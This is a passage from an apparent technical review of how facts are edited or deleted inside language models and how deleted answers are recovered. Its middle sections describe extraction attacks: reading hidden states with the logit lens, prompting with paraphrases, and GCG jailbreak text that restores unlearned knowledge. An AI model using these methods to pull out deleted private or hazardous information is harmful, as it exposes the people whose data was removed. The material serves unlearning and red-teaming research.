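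The second term doesn't always work. After GPT2-XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and note that numerical scores tend not to reflect it.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME's exact condition covers one fact. For thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which replaces the condition with a second squared error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to change and those of $V_1$ are their new values, the best compromise between old and new pairs is

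$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix to add, $R$ holds the gaps, and $C_0$ is the sample average of $kk^T$ times a number, typically 15,000. A larger number protects the old associations more strongly. A compromise means that the new value is only approximate. In the toy example, with $C_0 = C$, this formula would move the Alhambra's value 56% of the way from (3, 1) to (1, 5).

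MEMIT also divides the work among layers, because earlier research had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the search finds a target $z$ for the whole hidden state after layer 8, not just for one MLP output. The editor then works upwards. At layer $\ell$, the MLP output at the subject's last token should grow by

$$\frac{z - h^{8}}{8 - \ell + 1}$$

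where $h^{8}$ is the current hidden state after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 whatever is left. The editor has to run the model again after each layer, because a change at layer 3 alters the keys at layer 4.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch. The edited model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of target prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. It preferred the correct answer on 73.7% of neighbouring prompts, compared with 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied one fact at a time, worked well for up to ten facts but had begun to degrade by 32, and at 10,000 all three of its percentages were close to 50%. MEMIT took over seven hours to make the 10,000 edits, but the researchers ran the searches for $z$ one after another and could have run them in parallel.

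For a handful of facts, ROME's edits carry over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME's condition is exact. Batching also matters. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT was used on GPT-J one fact at a time, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily, though the model forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as it did with ROME. A developer who receives deletion requests every week is making successive edits like these, which is less favourable than editing in one batch.

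### Confining the change

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) handled repeated edits by restricting $\Delta$ to directions that the preserved facts don't use. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve, which they sampled from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. If $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer returns the same values for those keys as before.

To find such changes, the researchers decompose $K_0K_0^T$ into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that measures how much the preserved keys use it. They keep the directions whose number is close to zero, in practice below 0.01, and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$. Multiplying any update by $P = UU^T$ removes everything outside these directions. The formula becomes

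$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the update should also leave alone, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes. $P$ depends only on the preserved facts, so an editor computes it once and reuses it.

In the toy example, suppose that every preserved key is a multiple of the Prado's (1, 0). The only free direction is then (0, 1), and the update is

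$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Prado's value stays at exactly (2, 0). The Alhambra's value moves halfway, to (2, 3). That is enough to make "unknown" the top answer, with a score of 6 against 4 for "Spain".

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in sequence. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on target prompts, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on neighbouring prompts, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. This is a large improvement, but the unedited model scored 89.5% on neighbouring prompts, so the damage is still considerable. The guarantee holds only approximately for the sampled keys, and it depends on those keys staying the same when earlier layers change. It may not cover a neighbouring subject whose key resembles the edited one.

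### From inserting an answer to deleting one

All these formulas take the new value as given, so turning an editor into a deletion tool requires changing only the search for $v_*$ (or $z$ in MEMIT). The key, $C$ and the update rule stay the same. Patil and colleagues compared several objectives for the search. Two of them concern only the output. "Empty response" makes a meaningless string the new answer, and "fact erasure" lowers the probability of the old one. An attacker reading GPT-J's middle layers recovered the deleted answer 37% of the time when the empty response was "dummy", compared with 55% when it was "I don't know".

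They applied both objectives with ROME, with MEMIT on layers 5 to 7, and with constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning has no formula for the update. It trains a weight matrix by ordinary gradient steps, and after each step it moves any weight $\theta'$ that has strayed too far back into the range

$$\theta - \epsilon \le \theta' \le \theta + \epsilon$$

around its original value $\theta$. For inserting facts into GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.00005. The limit caps the change to every weight but takes no account of which keys the change affects, unlike $C$ in ROME.

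Patil and colleagues deleted CounterFact facts from GPT-J one at a time, with these results:

| Method | Objective | Share of intended probability change | Accuracy lost on random facts (points) | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Empty response | 99.6% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| ROME | Fact erasure | 99.7% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| MEMIT | Empty response | 87.5% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
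| MEMIT | Fact erasure | 98.7% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Empty response | 97.5% | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Fact erasure | 95.9% | 4.3 | 27.0 |

With every method, fact erasure damages neighbouring facts more than random ones. One likely reason is that the neighbours share the deleted answer, so an update that makes "Spain" less likely for the Alhambra also makes it less likely for any subject with a similar key. MEMIT appears to do the least damage, but its edits may just be weaker, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge. The damage also varies between models. On Llama-2-7B, fact erasure with ROME lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on random facts and 16.2 on neighbouring ones, even after the researchers had adjusted ROME's settings.

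The update affects the stored fact in the same way regardless of the objective. In the toy example, $\hat{W}$ still contains $W$, and the edit adds a correction of (−2, 4) whenever the Alhambra's key appears. The correction outweighs "Spain" but doesn't remove it, which is one reason researchers have been able to undo such edits.

### Washing out facts in bulk

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, argue that writing a new answer for every deleted fact uses up a model's limited capacity. Their method, LAW, changes the same MLP output matrices as MEMIT, but its objective contains no new answer. Let $K_w$ hold the keys of the unwanted facts. LAW looks for the $\Delta$ that disrupts their values as much as possible while limiting the disruption to everything else:

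$$\text{maximize } \lVert \Delta K_w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2}{\lVert K\rVert^2} \le \beta$$

The limit $\beta$ sets the trade-off. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to refit $W$ to all the facts except the unwanted ones, but that requires the original values, which nobody has. They take each key at the last token of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", whereas ROME takes it at the end of the subject's name.

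The exact solution to this problem isn't useful, because it uses the entire allowance on the one direction in which the unwanted keys most outweigh ordinary ones, which would leave many unwanted facts intact. The result therefore depends heavily on where the search starts. LAW starts from the update that MEMIT would make to replace every unwanted answer with an end-of-text marker, and sets $\beta$ 10% above the value for that update. With $\beta$ at 0.2 on GPT2-XL, starting from random numbers left 88% of the zsRE facts in place, while starting from MEMIT's update left 0.08%. After editing each layer, LAW also stops targeting facts that the model has already forgotten.

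The largest test used 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-J knew 40,182. A fact counted as known if the answer appeared in the next ten tokens the model generated.

| GPT-J | Unwanted facts still known | Average accuracy on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before washing | 100% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| LAW | 13.9% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning on end-of-text markers | 1.6% | 48.7% |

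Methods that trained the model against the unwanted text removed nearly all of it, but they also badly damaged the model, whose reasoning accuracy fell to about 17%. LAW did better on smaller sets. It removed all 1,951 of the zsRE facts that GPT-J knew and left 3% of the 5,702 CounterFact facts, compared with 21% for MEMIT.

LAW does better than MEMIT, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. On a score that gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer, MEMIT did slightly better on the Wikipedia facts (7.5%, compared with 8.5% for LAW, where lower is better). LAW also left behind 13.9% of the facts, which is more than 5,500. None of these scores covers the middle layers.

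### Removing a concept's features

Deleting everything a model knows about Harry Potter by editing individual facts would require a list of all those facts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits the concept directly. PISCES changes individual columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when that neuron responds.

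A single column may mix several concepts, so PISCES takes it apart with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that somebody has trained to rewrite a layer's outputs as sums of a few features chosen from a very large set, where each feature ideally stands for one idea. The edit has four steps:

1. Multiply each feature's vector by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states. Keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly concern the concept, and check them by hand.
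2. Measure how strongly each column activates each of these features. Let $m_f$ be the activation of feature $f$ in one column and $\hat{m}_f$ its maximum over all the columns.
3. Select the columns where $m_f \ge \tau\hat{m}_f$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Editing every column would damage the model, because the autoencoder introduces a small error each time it rebuilds one.
4. In the selected columns, replace $m_f$ with $-\mu\hat{m}_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. Then rebuild the columns and write them back into the model.

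If $\mu$ were zero, the last step would only remove the feature. A positive $\mu$ also makes the neuron's output oppose the concept, so PISCES may suppress the concept as well as erase it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, asking 50 open-ended questions about each. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM, which trains a small add-on to the weights. For each method, they tried 100 settings per concept and model. They also fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept, leaving out any passage that contained an answer, to see how much knowledge came back. The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's:

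| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
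| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally until fine-tuning. After it, the RMU model has recovered most of the concept and the PISCES model about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resists fine-tuning as well as PISCES does, but the model loses over 40% of its general knowledge, so MEMIT's resistance may only be a sign of that damage.

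PISCES can erase only concepts for which the autoencoder has a clear feature. It worked well for golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. Across the concepts, the better the features matched the concept, the less knowledge remained (a correlation of −0.72). Multiplying features by the output matrix is also less reliable in early layers, which is a weakness for deletion because models like GPT-J seem to retrieve facts in early-to-middle layers.

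### Editing the token embeddings

None of these edits changes the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. If the embedding for "Potter" already contains some information about the wizard, the residual stream carries that information to every MLP layer.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) introduces EMBER, a method that edits the embeddings of tokens associated with a concept by removing only the component specific to that concept. The results depended on the choice of direction as well as the choice of tokens. In one comparison, EMBER reduced accuracy on the concept to 45.8%, well below the accuracy that remained after other ways of editing the embeddings.

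Much of the knowledge still remains, and EMBER works best when combined with an edit to the MLP layers. Adding it to existing methods lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept by 8.1 points on average. The largest reduction, 14.7 points, came on Llama with SNMF, an MLP-editing method based on matrix factorization. On open-ended questions, adding EMBER sometimes raised accuracy slightly, but accuracy stayed far below the unedited model's.

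The gains after relearning are more relevant to deletion. On Gemma, fine-tuning restored accuracy to 56% after RMU alone, but only to 47% after RMU with EMBER. After SNMF with EMBER, fine-tuning recovered only six points on either model, the least of any method in the study. This suggests that some of the knowledge that returns after an MLP edit may come from the embeddings.

### Which method for which deletion

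All of these methods require access to the weights, so only a model's developer, or someone who has downloaded it, can use them. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | Weights changed | Largest test described here | Needed besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | One MLP matrix | One fact at a time | A prompt for the fact |
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Up to about ten facts before it degrades | A prompt and sample text |
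| MEMIT | Several MLP matrices | 10,000 edits in a batch | Prompts and sample text |
| AlphaEdit | Several MLP matrices | 2,000 edits in sequence | Prompts and a sample of facts to preserve |
| LAW | Several MLP matrices | 40,182 known facts | A list of facts and a MEMIT update |
| PISCES | Selected columns of MLP matrices | Eleven concepts | A sparse autoencoder for each MLP layer |
| EMBER | Token embeddings | Several concepts | The concept's tokens and, ideally, another method |

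For deleting one person's address, ROME with the empty-response objective is a reasonable starting point, and MEMIT is worth trying if ROME damages related facts. LAW suits a long list of facts that the developer can delete at once. AlphaEdit is designed for requests that arrive over months, but it was tested in that setting on inserting new answers. It also did poorly on Llama's concepts, so it is worth testing separately for deletion.

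PISCES has the strongest results for deleting a whole subject, if suitable autoencoders exist. Training them takes a lot of computation, but once they are trained, PISCES needs about the same computation for ten concepts as for one, whereas RMU needs ten times as much. EMBER's results suggest that it is better to edit the embeddings as well, especially if other people will be able to fine-tune the model.

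## Checking the middle layers for the deleted answer

Suppose a developer has edited GPT-J with ROME, and the model now completes the Alhambra prompt with "dummy". Patil and colleagues designed their extraction test to find out whether "Spain" is still in the model.

### Three attackers who would settle for a list

An attack succeeds if the deleted answer is among at most B candidates, where B is the attack budget. Earlier studies of extraction counted only a correct first guess, which amounts to setting B to one. Patil and colleagues think this misses too many real leaks, and describe three attackers who could use a longer list:

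- Someone who can check each guess, such as a thief trying passwords on an account.
- Someone who can act on every guess at once. A harasser with ten possible email addresses for a victim can write to all ten.
- The person the information concerns, or a regulator. They already know the answer and want to be sure that nobody else can get it. If you had asked a developer to delete your work address, you would not be satisfied with a model that reliably gave it up in a list of B addresses.

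The right budget B depends on how many guesses the attacker can try. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, B is five, but a harasser guessing someone's email address could write to hundreds of possible addresses. Patil and colleagues report most of their results at B = 20.

A whitebox attacker has the weights and can read the hidden states, while a blackbox attacker can only send prompts and receive sampled outputs. Neither needs to know the training text in which the fact appeared.

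### Scoring the attack and the edit

For N deleted facts, the attack's score is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,]$$

where $y_i$ is the deleted answer, $C_i$ is the list of at most B candidates, and the bracket counts 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The 38% recovery rate on GPT-J corresponds to 221 facts out of 587.

A developer could bring this score to zero by ruining the model, so the test also measures damage in two ways. For the first, the researchers ask the model about 100 random other facts after each edit and record the change in accuracy. For the second, they do the same with neighbouring facts that share the deleted fact's relation and answer, such as the Prado's being in Spain. An answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in a short passage that the model generates. An ideal deletion method would minimize

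$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(M^*, M)$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^*$ the edited one. The weight $\lambda$ expresses how much damage a leak is worth preventing. That differs between a phone number and a bomb recipe, so Patil and colleagues report the two quantities separately.

They also report the Rewrite Score, the share of the intended change in probability that an edit achieved. If the edit is supposed to make some target $y$ more likely in reply to the prompt $x$, the score is

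$$\frac{p(y \mid x; M^*) - p(y \mid x; M)}{1 - p(y \mid x; M)}$$

If the edit is supposed to make the true answer less likely, the score is $1 - p(y \mid x; M^*)/p(y \mid x; M)$. Lowering the probability of "Spain" from 40% to 0.1% would give a score of 99.75%. For an edit that inserts "dummy", the score measures only the probability of "dummy", not that of "Spain".

Patil and colleagues selected facts from CounterFact and zsRE whose answer was a single token and appeared in GPT-J's output. GPT-J also had to give the answer a probability of at least 2%, because a drop from a lower probability would mean little. This left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

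### Three ways to collect candidates

Two of the attacks are whitebox attacks that use the logit lens. Let $D^{(\ell)}$ be the probabilities that the lens gives to all the tokens in the vocabulary at layer $\ell$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of layers the attacker reads. The Head Projection attack takes the $k$ most likely tokens at each of these layers:

$$C_{\text{Head Projection}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

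The check takes $k$ tokens from each layer it examines, so its budget B is $k$ times the number of layers. For GPT-J, the best setting was four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, which gives B = 20. The list may contain fewer than twenty different tokens because the same token often appears in several layers.

The Probability Delta attack looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between one layer and the next:

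$$C_{\text{Delta}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big) \cup \text{bottom-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The idea is that a deleted answer has to rise in the middle layers before something suppresses it later. Such a token can stand out by its movement while it is still too unlikely for Head Projection to find. Suppose the lens shows these (invented) probabilities for a prompt about a university in Madrid:

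| Token | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 31% | 30% | −1 |
| a | 21% | 20% | −1 |
| Madrid | 11% | 12% | +1 |
| one | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Spain | 1% | 6% | +5 |

"Spain" ranks fifth at layer 19, so taking the top four tokens misses it, but taking the two tokens with the largest rises in probability finds it. On GPT-J, the attack worked best when it took the two largest rises at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23) and ignored the falls.

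The Input Rephrasing attack needs only blackbox access. It exploits the fact that edits don't carry over perfectly to paraphrases. After an edit to "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", the model may still answer "Spain" if the prompt ends "is located in the country of". With $R$ paraphrases $x_r$ and $S$ sampled answers to each,

$$C_{\text{Rephrase}} = \bigcup_{r=1}^{R} \big\{\hat{y}_s \sim P(y \mid x_r; M^*)\big\}_{s=1}^{S}$$

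so the budget is $R \times S$. Four paraphrases with five samples each worked best.

Patil and colleagues tuned all three attacks on 100 separate facts. Their rephrasing attack relied on knowing the answer. They gave their paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, kept the paraphrases that ended in the answer, and cut the answer off. An attacker who didn't know the answer would have to write paraphrases another way, though this isn't hard for a short factual question.

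### What the attacks recovered

The first edits to face these attacks had output-only objectives, which concern only the model's final answer. Besides the empty response and fact erasure, Patil and colleagues tried error injection, in which the edit inserts a false answer, such as "Portugal". No developer would want this for sensitive questions, but it is the usual test of an editing method. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against GPT-J with B = 20:

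| Facts | Method | Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Rewrite Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ROME | Empty response | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 99.6% |
| CounterFact | ROME | Fact erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 99.7% |
| CounterFact | ROME | Error injection | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 99.3% |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | Empty response | 67.1% | 72.6% | 49.3% | 87.5% |
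| CounterFact | MEMIT | Fact erasure | 39.2% | 46.2% | 34.1% | 98.7% |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | Error injection | 98.6% | 98.8% | 36.4% | 97.7% |
| zsRE | ROME | Empty response | 36.8% | 59.1% | 13.0% | 99.8% |
| zsRE | ROME | Fact erasure | 41.4% | 43.8% | 15.6% | 94.8% |
| zsRE | ROME | Error injection | 20.7% | 45.1% | 10.4% | 99.4% |
| zsRE | MEMIT | Empty response | 88.6% | 88.1% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
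| zsRE | MEMIT | Fact erasure | 42.5% | 42.1% | 22.2% | 91.3% |
| zsRE | MEMIT | Error injection | 89.7% | 80.6% | 32.6% | 85.9% |

The Rewrite Score is a poor measure of whether the answer is gone. It exceeds 90% in ten of the twelve rows, while the better whitebox attack recovers between 25% and nearly 100% of the answers. In the starkest case, Patil and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning to insert "dummy" in GPT2-XL. The Rewrite Score was 99.7%, but Head Projection still recovered 99.6% of the deleted answers.

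More guesses help the attacker only up to a point. Against ROME with the empty response, the Probability Delta attack succeeded 18% of the time with one guess, and no attack improved much beyond twenty guesses.

Two of the fine-tuning runs on GPT-J show how often the attacks succeed when practically nothing has been deleted, because the edits failed and the Rewrite Scores were almost exactly zero. On these models, Head Projection found 99% of the answers, Probability Delta 97% and Input Rephrasing only 76%. This lower baseline makes Input Rephrasing look weaker against deletion than it is. Against ROME with the empty response, each of the three attacks recovered between 37% and 39% of what it could find in a practically unedited model.

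By the same comparison, error injection on CounterFact removed almost nothing from the middle layers. The model gave the false answer, but the lens recovered the true one as often as in the unedited model.

Deleted answers were usually easier to recover after MEMIT than after ROME. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, though MEMIT's edits may just be weaker. On GPT2-XL, both methods achieved a Rewrite Score above 99% with the empty response, yet Head Projection recovered the answer after 87% of MEMIT's edits and 28% of ROME's. This is some evidence against the weaker-edit explanation, although the Rewrite Score may not capture every difference in strength.

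Rephrasing the question can recover more deleted answers than a whitebox attack. After fact erasure with ROME on Llama-2-7B, Input Rephrasing recovered 51% of the answers, while the whitebox attacks Head Projection and Probability Delta recovered 16% and 26%. A developer who inspects the middle layers still has to test other wordings of the question.

These experiments were easier than most real deletions in two respects. Every answer was a single token, whereas an address takes many, which an attacker would have to recover one at a time. Patil and colleagues expect that an attacker could do this with the lens, much as a model generates text, but they didn't test it. They also deleted only one fact at a time, so the results don't show how well hundreds of deleted facts would stay hidden in one model.

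### What a guesser would score

Patil and colleagues don't compare their attacks with guesses from someone who has no access to the model and knows the relation ("is in the country of") but nothing about the subject. That person could also list twenty countries and might include the right one, so it is hard to tell how much of a 38% success rate comes from the deleted fact.

Earlier papers also used this kind of baseline. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) ranks the possible answers to each relation by how often they occur in the test data, which gives the best score a model can get if it ignores the subject. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), always naming a relation's most common answer was right for 22.0% of a set of Wikidata facts. Probability Delta scored 18% with one guess, which is lower, but it was tested on different facts.

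We can roughly estimate the guesser's score on CounterFact, for which Meng and colleagues report an average of 60 different answers per relation. The score depends on how evenly the facts are spread over those answers. In the hypothetical uneven case below, five answers cover 8% of the facts each, fifteen cover 2% each, and the other forty share the remaining 30%.

| Guesses | Guesser's score, 60 equally common answers | Guesser's score, uneven answers |
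|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |

ROME's 38% would be barely above guessing if the answers were equally common, and far below it if they were as uneven as in the last column. Limiting the facts to single-token answers that GPT-J gets right probably makes guessing easier still, since models tend to get common answers right more often. So guessing alone could explain the rates between 20% and 40%, but not those near 90% and 100%, because hardly any relation is that easy to guess.

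A score below the guesser's can also show that the deleted answer is still recoverable. A model that was never trained on text about the Alhambra would presumably still predict a country at the end of the prompt, and its list would include the right one about as often as the guesser's. Suppose an edited model's list includes the right one only 2% of the time. The list may contain words like "the" and "a" instead of countries, which anyone can check by reading it. But if it does consist of countries, the edit must have pushed the right one down, and the attacker can look at the lowest-ranked countries instead. Among sixty countries, the twenty that the lens ranks lowest might include the deleted answer 90% of the time, so the attacker would find it more often than by guessing.

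A tester can get a fairer baseline than the guesser's by swapping candidate lists between facts that share a relation. If the candidates collected for the Colosseum include "Spain" as often as those collected for the Alhambra, the attack has revealed only that the answer is a country. The tester can check this by recounting the existing lists, without making any more edits.

The model may have guessed some of the "known" facts. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined the CounterFact facts that GPT2-XL gets right. It classed 510 as likely to rest on shallow cues and about 478 as likely to be exact recall, though some in either group could be lucky guesses. Cues such as the sound of a name may survive the deletion and let an attack succeed.

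### Later uses of the lens

Researchers have since applied the budget test to models that take images as well as text. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) keeps the attacks of Patil and colleagues and adds one that uses the change in the change between layers, $(D^{(\ell+2)} - D^{(\ell+1)}) - (D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)})$, which favours tokens whose rise suddenly speeds up or stops. Another attack repeats the question with an altered version of the image.

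The lens can also help a developer judge where to intervene. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), intervening at layer 30 of a multilingual model left the unwanted facts about as readable as before. Intervening at layers 9 and 16 reduced recall inside the model to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. Intervening at layer 2 damaged the model's ability to represent anything in languages not used for the unlearning, so a low score there would have been weak evidence of deletion.

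Low scores can be misleading even when the model still works. Some unlearning methods push hidden states in a new direction, and the output matrix may no longer decode them correctly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the lens did not reveal hazardous knowledge in models altered this way, although fine-tuning on a few examples restored it completely.

### Reading the weights instead of the hidden states

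Everything so far depends on running the model on a prompt. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, proposed checking the weights directly. They multiplied the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, which PISCES also edits, by the output matrix to see which tokens each column promotes. For one column in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-chat, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "Herm" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call such a column a concept vector and argue that a model that has really unlearned Harry Potter should no longer contain it.

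Finding these vectors took several rounds of selection, since the model has 352,256 columns:

1. The researchers discarded 30% of the columns in each layer, using the average score that a column gives to all tokens.
2. They had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining column expressed a single concept, and then went through the best ones by hand.
3. They added random noise to each chosen column and asked the model questions. They kept the column only if the answers about its concept changed substantially while those about five other concepts stayed similar.

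This gave 105 concept vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B, all in middle or upper layers. Early layers contained mostly general ideas or grammatical patterns.

To test an unlearning method, the researchers compare each vector before and after. One measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vector still points the same way. Another is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of top tokens, $T$ and $\hat{T}$:

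$$\frac{|T \cap \hat{T}|}{|T \cup \hat{T}|}$$

With 200 tokens in each set, a value of 0.98 means that about 198 are the same. They also compare the model's new answers with its old ones using BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 1. They include Needle as a reference. It adds noise directly to the known concept vector, then trains only that vector to make text about the concept less likely. An ordinary developer would have to locate the vector before applying Needle.

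Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, the published version of the study, added RMU to the comparison. These are its results for Llama:

| Method | Jaccard similarity of top tokens | Cosine similarity | Overlap with old answers, unlearned concept | Overlap with old answers, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
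| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, empty response | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make text about the concept less likely while limiting changes to other text. DPO trains it to prefer passages about something else. Both greatly changed the model's answers, including those about other concepts, but left the concept vectors almost unchanged. MEMIT changed the vectors more, but about 168 of the top 200 tokens remained.

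An unchanged vector doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is accessible. Fine-tuning spreads small changes over billions of weights, so any single column should look much the same afterwards. Hong and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the vectors responded to questions about ten concepts. The average response was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after DPO. When they added text generated by GCG, an automated method for breaking a model's safeguards, the response in the DPO model rose to 2.92, higher than the original model's response to a plain question. DPO had made the model use these vectors less, and the GCG text reversed that. Questions in a language with little training data lowered the response to 0.81, possibly because the model uses different vectors for the same topic in other languages.

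The results for Needle suggest that removing the vectors matters. On the ten concepts, a Needle-edited Llama could keep an overlap of 0.7 to 0.8 with its old answers about other topics, while its answers to attacks on the unlearned concept overlapped by no more than 0.05. But the researchers chose these concepts because their vectors were unusually specific. Across the whole benchmark, overlap on the unlearned concept was still 0.53, so much of the knowledge must lie outside the one vector. The side effects are also uncertain, because Needle's overlap on other concepts was 0.947 in the published version and 0.534 in the 2024 version.

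The check covers only MLP layers and only concepts with a clear vector of their own. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that changing the vector is at best a necessary condition for unlearning. A column can also carry several concepts, which is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues later edited features within columns.

The check can give the wrong result for a single fact. In the toy example of ROME, the first column of $W$ is also the Prado's value. The edit changed this column but left "Spain" as its top token, so the edit fails by Hong and colleagues' standard. But the model needs that column to place the Prado in Spain, and erasing it would remove both facts.

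## Deleting the answer from the hidden states of several layers

An objective that depends only on the model's output does not penalize an edit for leaving "Spain" in layer 20. Patil and colleagues therefore designed two layered objectives, which also depend on what the logit lens shows at a set of intermediate layers. These objectives change only the search for the new value. ROME still edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which comes before all the layers that the objective covers, so one new value can affect them all.

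### Two objectives for the middle layers

The Head Projection defence tries to push the answer out of the top $k$ tokens at each chosen layer. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \max\big(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers, $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the probability that the lens gives the deleted answer at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_{k}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at that layer, and $m$ is a margin. Once the answer is at least $m$ below the $k$-th token, the layer contributes nothing more to the loss. The search can get there by lowering the answer or by raising the $k$-th token.

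The Max-Entropy defence tries to make all tokens equally likely at each layer. It maximizes the average entropy of the lens's distributions:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_{y}\log D^{(\ell)}_{y}$$

where $y$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The toy model with three tokens shows how the two objectives differ. Its hidden state at layer 20 was (3, 1), which strongly favoured "Spain". The table compares this state with two possible replacements, taking $k = 2$ and $m = 0.05$:

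| Hidden state at layer 20 | Spain | Italy | unknown | Head Projection loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), original | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| (1, 3) | 2% | 12% | 87% | 0 | 0.44 |
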